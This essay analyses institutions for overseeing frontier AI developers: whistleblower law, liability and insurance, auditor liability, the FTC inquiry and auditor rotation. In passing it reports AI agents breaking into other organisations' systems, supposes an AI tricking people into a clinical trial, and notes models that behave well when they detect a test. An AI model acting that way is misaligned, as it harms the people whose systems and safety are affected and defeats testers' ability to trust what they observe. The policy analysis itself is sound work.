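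Insiders need a way to report outside the company when management is the problem, but an outside report helps only if the recipient can act on it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make a developer change anything, and the attorney general has no clear mandate when nobody has broken a law. In Europe, the AI Office has its own whistleblowing channel and can order corrections, so a report there has a better chance of leading to action.

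Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. They propose extending the federal bill to outside evaluators. The current bill would not cover a METR researcher who discovers that a developer has hidden test results, because the researcher is not the developer's employee or contractor.

### Burden of proof

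Employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. If she had to prove OpenAI's motive, she would need evidence that only OpenAI holds.

Both SB 53 and the federal bill therefore shift the burden of proof to the employer once the employee shows that the report was probably one factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise.

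Even a favourable burden of proof helps only people who are willing to sue. SB 53 allows a court to order an employer to stop retaliating while the case continues, which matters to someone whose visa or next batch of shares depends on the job. The federal bill doesn't explicitly provide for such orders. Funders can pay for insiders' lawyers and living costs without any new law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, where one of Gitau's co-authors works, already offers defence grants and lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions.

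### False and self-serving reports

Rewards and job protection could tempt people to exaggerate or delay reports. Someone who expects to lose their job for poor work might file a report to make dismissal harder, and someone seeking a reward might wait for a problem to grow so that the penalty is larger. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the larger rewards in health care had produced more frivolous suits. Legislators can limit the temptation by paying only for confirmed reports and paying more for early ones. SB 53 leaves companies free to discipline a covered employee for unrelated conduct, even while a court order is in force.

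False alarms cost money, but probably little compared with the damage a true report can prevent. If checking a report costs $50,000 and only one in 20 reveals a real danger, each real danger costs $1 million to find, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. False alarms are a bigger problem when experts disagree about whether something is dangerous, because checking may not settle the question. An agency without technical staff could also spend its time on false alarms or dismiss reports of real dangers.

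An informant's motives matter less when the claim is easy to check. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still owns equity in OpenAI, and a suspicious listener could think this influenced his warning. If he had supplied a test log, a regulator could have checked it without considering his motives. But he offered a general warning, so the public could judge it only by his character and experience.

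### When silence looks like safety

A company may receive no internal reports because it is safe or because its staff are afraid to speak up. Suppose that 500 employees work on safety-relevant tasks, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of noticing something worth reporting. The chance that none of them notices anything in a year is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. If the company receives no reports that year, its directors should suspect a problem with the reporting channel before concluding that the company is safe. They can test this with an inexpensive anonymous survey that asks staff whether they have held back a concern.

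When outsiders discover a flaw, directors should also find out whether an employee already knew about it and, if so, why no report reached them. It is a bad sign if serious warnings come mainly from people who have just resigned, or if they increase soon after shares vest. A regulator should worry when it rejects many complaints because the informant had the wrong kind of contract, as happened under Sarbanes-Oxley.

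Protection and financial rewards cannot produce reports of dangers that nobody has noticed. A law that protects only reports of a specific danger may not cover an employee who feels uneasy but cannot say what the danger is. Testers may also find nothing to report if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

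## Making companies and auditors pay for failures

Acting on a warning from an insider or an auditor usually costs a company money, because it may have to delay a release, retrain a model or turn customers away. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, makes it expensive to ignore the warning as well. A company that cares only about money will act if:

r × q × D > C

Here r is how much acting would lower the probability of harm, q is the chance the company would have to pay if the harm occurred, D is the payment, and C is the cost of acting. Suppose a tester reports a flaw that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and a complete fix costs $40 million. If the company would certainly have to pay for the damage, the fix saves it an expected $100 million. If victims would win only one case in four, the expected saving falls to $25 million, which is less than the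 cost of the fix, so the company leaves the flaw alone.

### Negligence and strict liability

Victims who sue for negligence must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development the same way.

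Weil objects to negligence liability mainly because courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood model. A developer can then satisfy the law with standard precautions that its own engineers expect to fail. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions.

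A written warning also affects a company differently under the two rules. In a negligence case, a warning that managers ignored is strong evidence of carelessness, so it raises q. Under strict liability, the company would owe the money anyway, and the warning is useful to it mainly for showing where a repair would save money.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Neither rule fully deters a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the harm it might cause. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a developer that can pay only $100 billion faces an expected payment of $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

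The developer has even less financial incentive to take measures that only limit the damage. Halving the harm to $500 billion would spare others an expected $5 billion but save the developer nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way.

A limit of about $100 billion is realistic for one of the richest developers. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it applied to go public and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Suppliers with claims under those contracts might compete with victims for the money. Shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, which adds to the deterrent, but they can't lose more than that, however great the harm.

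### Charging for near misses

A company that could not pay for a catastrophe can still pay for a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts use such accidents to charge companies for the larger risk by adding punitive damages to victims' compensation.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the court awards the victims another $2 billion, or $20 million each.

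The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If N near misses occur for every catastrophe that causes harm H, each near miss must cost the company H/N to cover the whole risk. In the clinical trial example, $2 billion is the right sum if there are 500 near misses per catastrophe, which requires practically every such deployment to end in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, there would be 50 near misses per catastrophe, and each would have to cost $20 billion. With fewer than ten near misses per catastrophe, the payment for each would exceed the $100 billion that the developer in the earlier example could pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if near misses are rare, and would then consider requiring official approval before release.

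US law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let punitive damages exceed compensation by a large multiple. In Weil's example, they are 200 times compensation. State courts could relax these rules, but Weil prefers legislation because companies need to know the rules before they decide what to build.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one expert witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.002 per cent, their estimates imply awards of $2 billion and $20 million. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risk, and must do so before any accident has shown how the system fails. That is a fair point, but a regulator who only has to decide whether a risk is too high can work with a much rougher estimate than a jury that must set a dollar amount.

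A more awkward objection is that companies might prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. A developer could, for instance, keep its model out of clinical trials, where deception leads to lawsuits, but leave it unrestricted inside the company. Weil conceded this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and suggested setting the highest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent the catastrophe. Courts would then also need to estimate how much preventing each kind of accident would reduce the catastrophic risk.

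### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Developers would then pay for risk when they deployed a model, before any accident. An insurer would have to agree that the risk was acceptable, which helps if the developer's managers are too optimistic. A company that could neither buy a policy nor set aside enough of its own capital could not deploy its model. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law and AI, likewise recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, with strict liability for some harms.

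Insurers may be unable to sell that much cover. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A year later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told prospective investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, had the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

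Insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI and selling separate AI policies. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this to the history of cyber risk, which insurers first covered by default, then excluded, and finally insured through a separate market. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions and to buy frontier AI only from companies with insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

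A legislator who makes insurance compulsory must decide how much cover to require. A $300 million requirement would cover 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion catastrophe, but requiring the full $1 trillion would stop deployment, because no developer could meet it. Between these extremes, insurance can make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, but it adds little deterrence for harm above the policy's limit.

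### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Critics of liability fear that it makes people too careful. Doctors, for example, may order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, a habit known as defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measures this habit using an unusual rule in the US military's health system. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their dependents and military retirees can sue in either place.

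Frakes and Gruber used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on hospital inpatients. To separate the effect of liability from other differences between the hospitals, they compared the difference between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients with the same difference for patients who could sue in both places. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

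Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care, measured by spending, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The difference was greatest in diagnosis, where they had 22 per cent fewer tests. Frakes and Gruber found no sign of more deaths or hospital readmissions among these patients, but they call the evidence suggestive and could have missed small harms. Military doctors are also more likely than others to earn a salary, which may change how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

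Liability does not always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, a follow-up study of childbirth in the same health system, found that immunity from lawsuits was associated with more caesarean sections and more intensive treatment. Doctors who could be sued may have avoided operations that might lead to a claim.

In these results, liability changed what professionals did, especially how hard they searched for problems, so AI developers who feared lawsuits would probably test more. But the case for liability also assumes that more searching prevents harm, and the results from the military hospitals did not support that. Extra tests could achieve more in AI, where developers have fewer established tests, but developers might also choose tests that would impress a jury over tests likely to expose a new danger. A study of ordinary malpractice also can't show how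 a company would respond to a risk that could bankrupt it.

Weil responds to the objection that strict liability would make developers too cautious by arguing that it discourages a release only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits. This holds if the developer receives the benefits. But suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, bring other people $10 billion of benefits and cause $2 billion of expected harm. A fully liable developer would hold the model back, even though releasing it would do more good than harm. Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits or prizes for the benefits, and leave the developer liable for the harm.

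### Proving what caused the harm

Lawsuits cannot address every harm, because victims must trace their injury to a particular company. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes a model that foreign competitors learn from. Their progress could push a domestic rival to rush to release a dangerous system. The first developer would have made any resulting accident more likely, but no court would make it pay.

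According to National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, courts would also have to decide whether an AI agent is a product or a service, what counts as a defect in a system designed to act on its own, and which of the companies involved is responsible. Until they do, a developer can reasonably hope that q is low.

Secrecy lowers q further. The developer holds the logs and test results that would explain a failure, and a hospital hacked by an AI agent may not know whose model did it. Strict liability removes the need to prove what managers knew or neglected, but the victim still has to identify the model. Government agencies that can demand documents and legally protected whistleblowers can help.

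### Liability for auditors

Making auditors pay for what they miss could improve their work or drive them out, depending on how much they must pay. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million and has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a flaw that causes $10 billion of harm. Full liability would cost the auditor an expected $10 million, ten times its fee. A large firm with assets to lose would decline the work, or qualify its conclusions so heavily that nobody could rely on them. A nonprofit with $5 million in the bank could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be only $5,000, too little to make it work much more carefully.

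Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which shield good-faith auditors from legal claims, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. This condition is meant to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody answers for a bad audit. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" could also revoke accreditation, a threat that would deter even auditors with no money to pay damages.

It also matters whether an auditor missed a flaw or concealed it. Punishing concealment improves truthful reporting without penalizing honest auditors. Anthropic's draft federal bill moves in this direction by requiring registered evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But an auditor penalized only for concealing what it knows has a reason to look less hard. A workable rule would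 add a required set of tests and a capped penalty for skipping them. With a cap of five times the fee, the auditor in the example would risk $5 million, which it might well be able to insure against.

Small evaluators can incur legal costs even when nobody sues them. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has included METR in its inquiry into rogue AI agents. METR's evidence could be valuable because it has investigated several of the incidents. But nonprofits may become reluctant to investigate incidents if doing so always leads to legal bills.

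### The FTC inquiry

The FTC's inquiry began in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly entered other organisations' systems. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). By early November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026). Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

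The FTC can act against AI developers for such failures without a new AI law. It could argue that a developer acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent whose ability to hack was foreseeable, or deceptively by overstating its safeguards. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that developers who instruct them should be liable for the harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

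The agency's greatest advantage over private victims is that it can compel evidence. But a charge of deception depends on what a company has promised, and a company that openly warns of catastrophe, as Anthropic did in its 93 pages of risks, is harder to accuse of hiding the danger.

### The law at the end of 2026

Existing penalties are small. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for one violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. If following its own safety framework would delay a release at a cost of $40 million, it would be much cheaper for the developer to break the framework and pay the fine. Victims receive nothing from the fine and must still sue under ordinary law. States can also use their older consumer protection laws, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following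 safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in October.

The broadest liability proposal in Congress is Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would let people bring negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty claims against developers, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. In October, a House Democrat circulated another draft that would make it easier to sue developers, Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

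Senate leaders have discussed a narrower "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump considered existing powers adequate, which suggests he would not sign such a bill.

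A federal law could also weaken the states' penalties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews, and would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, was reworking the Act to override only less strict state laws.

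In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence from companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This directive imposes strict liability for defective products, explicitly including software, and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. It covers injury to individuals and damage to their property, so a company hacked by an AI agent could not use it to claim compensation.

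### Reasons not to know

Liability can discourage a company from learning about its own risks if the law punishes only those who knew of them. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by never testing for hacking ability.

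Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that costs $50 million to repair. Left in place, the flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. A company that tests, and repairs whatever it finds, spends an expected $6 million. What it would owe without the test depends on the rule:

| Rule | Expected payment without the test | Does the company test? |
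|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | Yes |
| Liable only if it knew | Nothing | No |
| Liable if it knew or had reason to know | $10 million × the chance that a court finds it had reason to know | Only if that chance exceeds 60 per cent |

A regulator or board can look for signs of deliberate ignorance. A company may stop testing for a danger just as its models become more capable of causing it. Staff may begin to report bad results by phone instead of in writing, or managers may keep logs for less time. Because reviewers had audit trails, Ferguson could argue that agents had followed instructions, and a company that expects such arguments in court has a reason to keep less detailed records. Late disclosure is another possible sign. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed telling the authorities about some incidents, according to Infobae, although a company may also need time to establish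 what happened.

Legislators can counter these habits by making it an offence to skip the tests or fail to keep the records. They can also let courts presume that missing logs would have supported the victim. A private funder of an audit can insist that the auditor send every finding to the company's board in writing, so that the directors cannot claim that nobody told them.

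## Rotating inspectors and auditors

An auditor who exchanges favours with a company's staff will report few problems to its directors, even if required to put every finding in writing. These favours depend on repeated dealings. An inspector who overlooks a skipped test this year may expect help finding a job next year, and both sides can see whether the other keeps to the arrangement. Rotation moves the inspector on before the company can return the favour. More clearly than any other institutional reform, it gives up some ability in return for honesty, because it also removes someone who knows which engineer to ask and which logs are unreliable.

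In the oversight chain, rotation is worthwhile only if the gain in honest reporting outweighs the loss of experience. Suppose an experienced inspector detects 80 per cent of serious problems and a newcomer detects 60 per cent. To make up for the loss, truthful reporting must become a third more likely, for example by rising from 60 to 80 per cent. If experienced inspectors already report more than 75 per cent of what they find, even newcomers who report everything they find will report fewer problems overall.

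### Bribery games with fixed and changing partners

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of federal staff in posts prone to corruption, although nobody had shown that it worked. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea on participants in Bonn, most of them students. Half played companies and half played officials, and they earned talers, an invented currency that they later exchanged for cash. The instructions never mentioned bribery. Each of the 30 rounds had three steps:

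1. The company could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, for a fee of 2 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the amount tripled on its way to the official. There was also a 0.3 per cent chance that both players lost all their talers and had to stop playing.
3. The official made either an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, or a harmful one, which paid the company 56 and the official 30. A harmful decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers.

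Suppose the company offers 6 talers. If the official accepts and returns the favour, both end the round with 48 talers. An official who accepts and then decides honestly gets 54, so cheating the company brings an extra 6 talers once. If the two meet in every round, the company will probably stop paying, and the official will earn 12 talers less in each later round. An official who faces a different, unsuspecting company each time loses no later income by cheating.

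Abbink compared 54 participants, whom the software rematched at random every round, with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment.

| | Fixed pairs | Random rematching |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more companies offered after a harmful decision than after an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |

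Rematching officials with different potential bribers cut bribes by 44 per cent and harmful decisions by 67 per cent. Officials turned down bribes about as often as before, but those who accepted them were less likely to do what the briber wanted.

The officials in this game had nothing to learn about the companies, so the results show how much rotation improves honesty but, as Abbink acknowledges, do not measure the knowledge lost when officials rotate. The players were also anonymous, so each company kept meeting the same three officials without recognising them, whereas inspectors in a small field know whom they are likely to meet again.

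In later experiments, rotation consistently changed how officials behaved, but it did not always discourage companies from offering bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. German companies offered fewer and smaller bribes in response, while Chinese companies did not cut back significantly. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Fišar, Špalek and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of companies offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. An AI regulator that rotates its inspectors should therefore not expect companies to stop trying to influence them.

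Rotation may also matter less in a real bureaucracy than in a laboratory. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* compared Chinese provinces between 1998 and 2013. The share of rotated officials had little effect on how vigorously a province pursued corruption, while the national government's priorities had a strong effect.

### A new partner or a new audit firm

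Company audits provide better evidence on the loss of knowledge, because auditors need years to get to know a large client. Since a reform in 2014, the European Union has limited how long an audit firm and its partner, the senior auditor in charge, may audit the same listed company. A firm may serve for ten years, although member states can allow up to 20 after a public tender or 24 if two firms share the audit. It must then stay away for four years. A partner may serve for seven years and must then stay away for three. The United States requires partners to rotate every five years but has rejected compulsory rotation of firms.

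Italy limited how long audit partners and audit firms could serve the same company earlier than most of Europe did. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) examines 227 companies listed there from 2006 to 2012. The rules forced 150 changes of partner, 76 of which came with a change of firm. The study uses three measures of how far a company's accounts departed from what its sales and cash flows would predict. It treats a large departure as a sign of a weak audit because it suggests that managers shaped the figures and the auditor let them.

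In the year a new audit partner arrived, one of the three measures fell by 36 per cent of its average and the other two by 26 per cent of theirs. Changing the audit firm as well did not increase the gain, and on one measure it significantly reduced it. Horton and colleagues also found no link between a new firm and better audits from 1993 to 2004, when Italy required only firms to rotate.

Yet the benefit of changing partners may depend on the threat of a new firm taking over. A partner who knows that a competitor will soon read the files has more reason to correct old mistakes than one whose successor is a colleague. Horton and colleagues note that research found no such gain from new partners in the US, where firm rotation is not compulsory. They could not test this explanation because Italy never had a period in which only partners rotated.

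Other evidence favours changing the audit firm, not just the partner. Federsel's *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* examined 6,103 yearly audit reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. Auditors must list the matters that most needed their attention, so a changed list suggests that they took a fresh look at the company. The lists changed markedly when a new firm took over but only slightly when a new partner did. A new partner usually inherits the team, the firm's standard methods and the old working papers.

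A new firm may raise different topics that are no better, or simply describe the same risks differently. The Italian results are more informative about the quality of ordinary audits. But overseers of AI also have to find dangers that nobody has listed before, and Federsel's results are a reason to occasionally bring in an organisation with other methods for that purpose, though the effect lasted only for the year of the change.

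### The last years of a term

An overseer who will soon leave has less reason to keep learning about the company. Italy limited audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so a firm could have one partner for seven years and another for only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found that the shorter terms were associated with worse audits. They had expected this because a partner with a short term has little time to benefit from learning about the client, receives too little of the predecessor's unwritten knowledge and faces weak checks from a successor.

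The final year has a similar problem. *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn, 2014) found in an experiment that experienced auditors put in less effort in the year before they rotated off. According to Federsel, a later version found a smaller drop when auditors faced stricter scrutiny. But Federsel also cites Chinese evidence of better audits in both a partner's last year and the successor's first.

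*Mandatory Audit Rotation*, a study of several countries, found that audits improved on average after governments introduced rotation rules, but were worse in the years just before and after each change of auditor. It suggests detailed handover files and a second reviewer during a new auditor's first year. Back-checks could help in the last year if they become more frequent as the auditor's term runs out.

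### Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lengthened its inspectors' terms twice. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who live nearby and watch daily operations. It planned early on to move them at least every five years, but delayed the plan because many might resign. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that inspectors lost an average of $7,700 when they moved house, and thought there were better ways to keep them objective.

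The five-year limit eventually took effect. NRC (1997) concluded that it seemed to have helped, but the agency was already preparing to try seven years to balance objectivity with experience. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded that the commissioners raised the limit to ten years in September 2025 because inspector posts were still hard to fill. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, blamed part of the difficulty on making inspectors move every seven years. Neither document cites evidence that inspectors stay objective for ten years. The commissioners also opened the posts to physical scientists and approved up to three years of full-time telework after a term ends, so that inspectors need not move immediately.

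Other rules partly make up for the longer terms. Operating reactor sites have at least two resident inspectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), so one can stay when the other leaves. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants to spend at least one week a year at another site. A promotion at the same site does not restart the ten years, and inspectors should not normally return to a site even after working elsewhere. The rules for company auditors are weaker, and *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) describes partners who get around them by stepping down before they reach the limit and later returning to the same client.

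### Choosing whom to rotate in AI oversight

Rotation reduces personal ties between reviewers and a company, but not the evaluator's dependence on that company. A new lead reviewer at METR would probably have fewer friends among the Anthropic staff under review, but would still need Anthropic's consent. In Gujarat, a three-year cap on auditing the same plant did not stop false reports, because each new auditor also depended on plants for work. An agency should therefore settle who appoints and pays its auditors before it tries to rotate them.

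It can then rotate one person, a whole team or the evaluating organisation.

| Who changes | What rotation breaks | What it loses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | Friendships and informal deals | One person's contacts and unwritten knowledge | Any permanent team |
| Whole team | The team's shared assumptions as well | Most unwritten knowledge of the company | After the team has missed or hidden a serious problem |
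| Organisation | Its standard methods and its hope of renewal as well | Everything that is not in the files | Fields with several qualified evaluators |

The right term length depends on how long it takes to learn how the company works. If that takes six months, a reviewer spends half of a one-year term learning, a sixth of a three-year term, and a twentieth of a ten-year term. Terms much longer than three years save little more time, and they give reviewers longer to form ties with the company. A ten-year limit adopted today would not force anyone out until the end of 2036, which may be too late to matter for AI.

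A reasonable start would be to limit lead reviewers to three years and organisations to six. An organisation could then use two lead reviewers in succession for equal terms, without the short leftover term that occurs in Italy. A team with two leads at once could replace one every 18 months, so that a newcomer always works beside someone with at least 18 months' experience. These limits are a judgement, since nobody has tested rotation among AI evaluators.

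Overlap between the outgoing and incoming reviewers preserves some knowledge that would otherwise be lost. At reactor sites, the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) calls for at least a week of overlap. The incoming inspector works through a checklist that includes the past two years of inspection reports and allegations, and meets the plant's managers and the head of its programme for employee concerns. At the fuel plants, the overlap is typically about three months. An AI evaluator could use a similar list that also covers past incidents, known gaps in the logs and promises the company has not yet kept.

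A thorough handover can also pass on the predecessor's blind spots. To avoid this, the newcomer could spend the first two weeks with the raw records and write down their main concerns before reading earlier conclusions. They could also repeat a few of the predecessor's tests during this time. Reviewers who expect their tests to be repeated would have a reason to do them properly.

### Too few replacements

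In a small field, rotation may replace someone with a much less able person, or there may be no replacement at all. The Scottish accountants' institute ICAS warned of this problem in specialised industries when Britain limited audit partners to five years, according to Accountancy Age's *Audits threatened by partner rotation, warns ICAS*. *Mandatory Partner Rotation and Audit Quality*, which uses internal data from a large audit firm, found that rotation improved audits in the year of the change only at the firm's larger offices. A plausible reason is that larger offices have more people to choose from.

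The field of AI evaluation resembles a small office because its few hundred specialists work on very different subjects. Replacing SecureBio with an evaluator that has no biologists would do far more harm than good.

A small pool also makes rotation less effective. If N teams take turns at a company and each serves for T years, a team returns after (N − 1) × T years. With five teams and three-year terms, that takes 12 years. With two teams, it takes only three, so both sides know the company can still return a favour. Rotating organisations among fewer than about three qualified candidates therefore achieves little. It also exposes each developer's secrets to its competitors' auditors, which could make developers less willing to grant deep access.

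If replacements are scarce, an agency can keep its specialists and rotate only the person who signs the findings. It can also send each specialist to another developer for a week each year, much as the NRC sends its inspectors to other sites, and have a visitor repeat some of the specialist's tests. A funder who wants faster rotation should first pay to train new evaluators.

### Rotation that is too slow or too fast

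Planted faults can help an agency decide how often to rotate reviewers, because a reviewer risks nothing by reporting one. The agency should record how many planted and real faults each reviewer reports, and how long the reviewer has been in the post. If reviewers are still getting better at catching planted faults when they leave, they are leaving too early. If their catch rate for planted faults holds steady while their reports of real faults fall, they may have grown too close to the company. The company may also have become safer, so someone from outside should check a sample of its records before the agency decides.

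Rotation is probably too slow if each report repeats the last one's topics, company staff can predict the reviewer's questions, or new reviewers keep finding old problems their predecessors should have seen. It is also a bad sign if reviewers and company staff informally agree on findings before anyone writes them down.

When rotation is too fast, the easiest sign to spot is empty posts. The NRC tracks them, and in 2025 seven of its resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing, an improvement on earlier years. Another sign is that new reviewers ask for documents the agency already holds, or rely on the company's staff to tell them what matters. If findings drop around every handover and recover months later, the agency should first try a longer overlap, which preserves more independence than doubling the term or ending rotation.

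## Estimating what cognitive enhancement would add

Honest, well-paid and regularly rotated overseers still cannot report a fault that nobody can recognise. Supporters of cognitive enhancement want to overcome this limit by raising human ability. How much this would improve oversight depends on how many IQ points a method adds and how many more faults someone with those extra points would find.

### The argument that present ability is not enough

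Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for enhancement. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI development. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what people want, is solvable but far beyond present researchers. They also argue that a researcher's belief that a solution works is weak evidence that it does. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners kept believing that they were close to turning lead into gold.

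For AI oversight, this claim is about whether a reviewer who has to approve a developer's plan for controlling a very capable model can tell if the plan would work. If the best researchers cannot tell, an auditor with access to every log cannot either. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI to settle the question. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem the best researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They hope instead for people somewhat more capable than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, who might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't.

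The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reached a similar view from experience. According to Mother Jones (2026), he spent seven years on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve it. He now runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, which argues for editing the genes of human embryos. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he points out that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. For example, a surgeon has to know where to cut to help a patient, while anyone with a knife can injure one. He adds that engineers can normally succeed without fully understanding what they build, because they learn from failures. If the first failure would kill everyone, they have to get the theory right beforehand, and he thinks the world is short of the necessary ideas.

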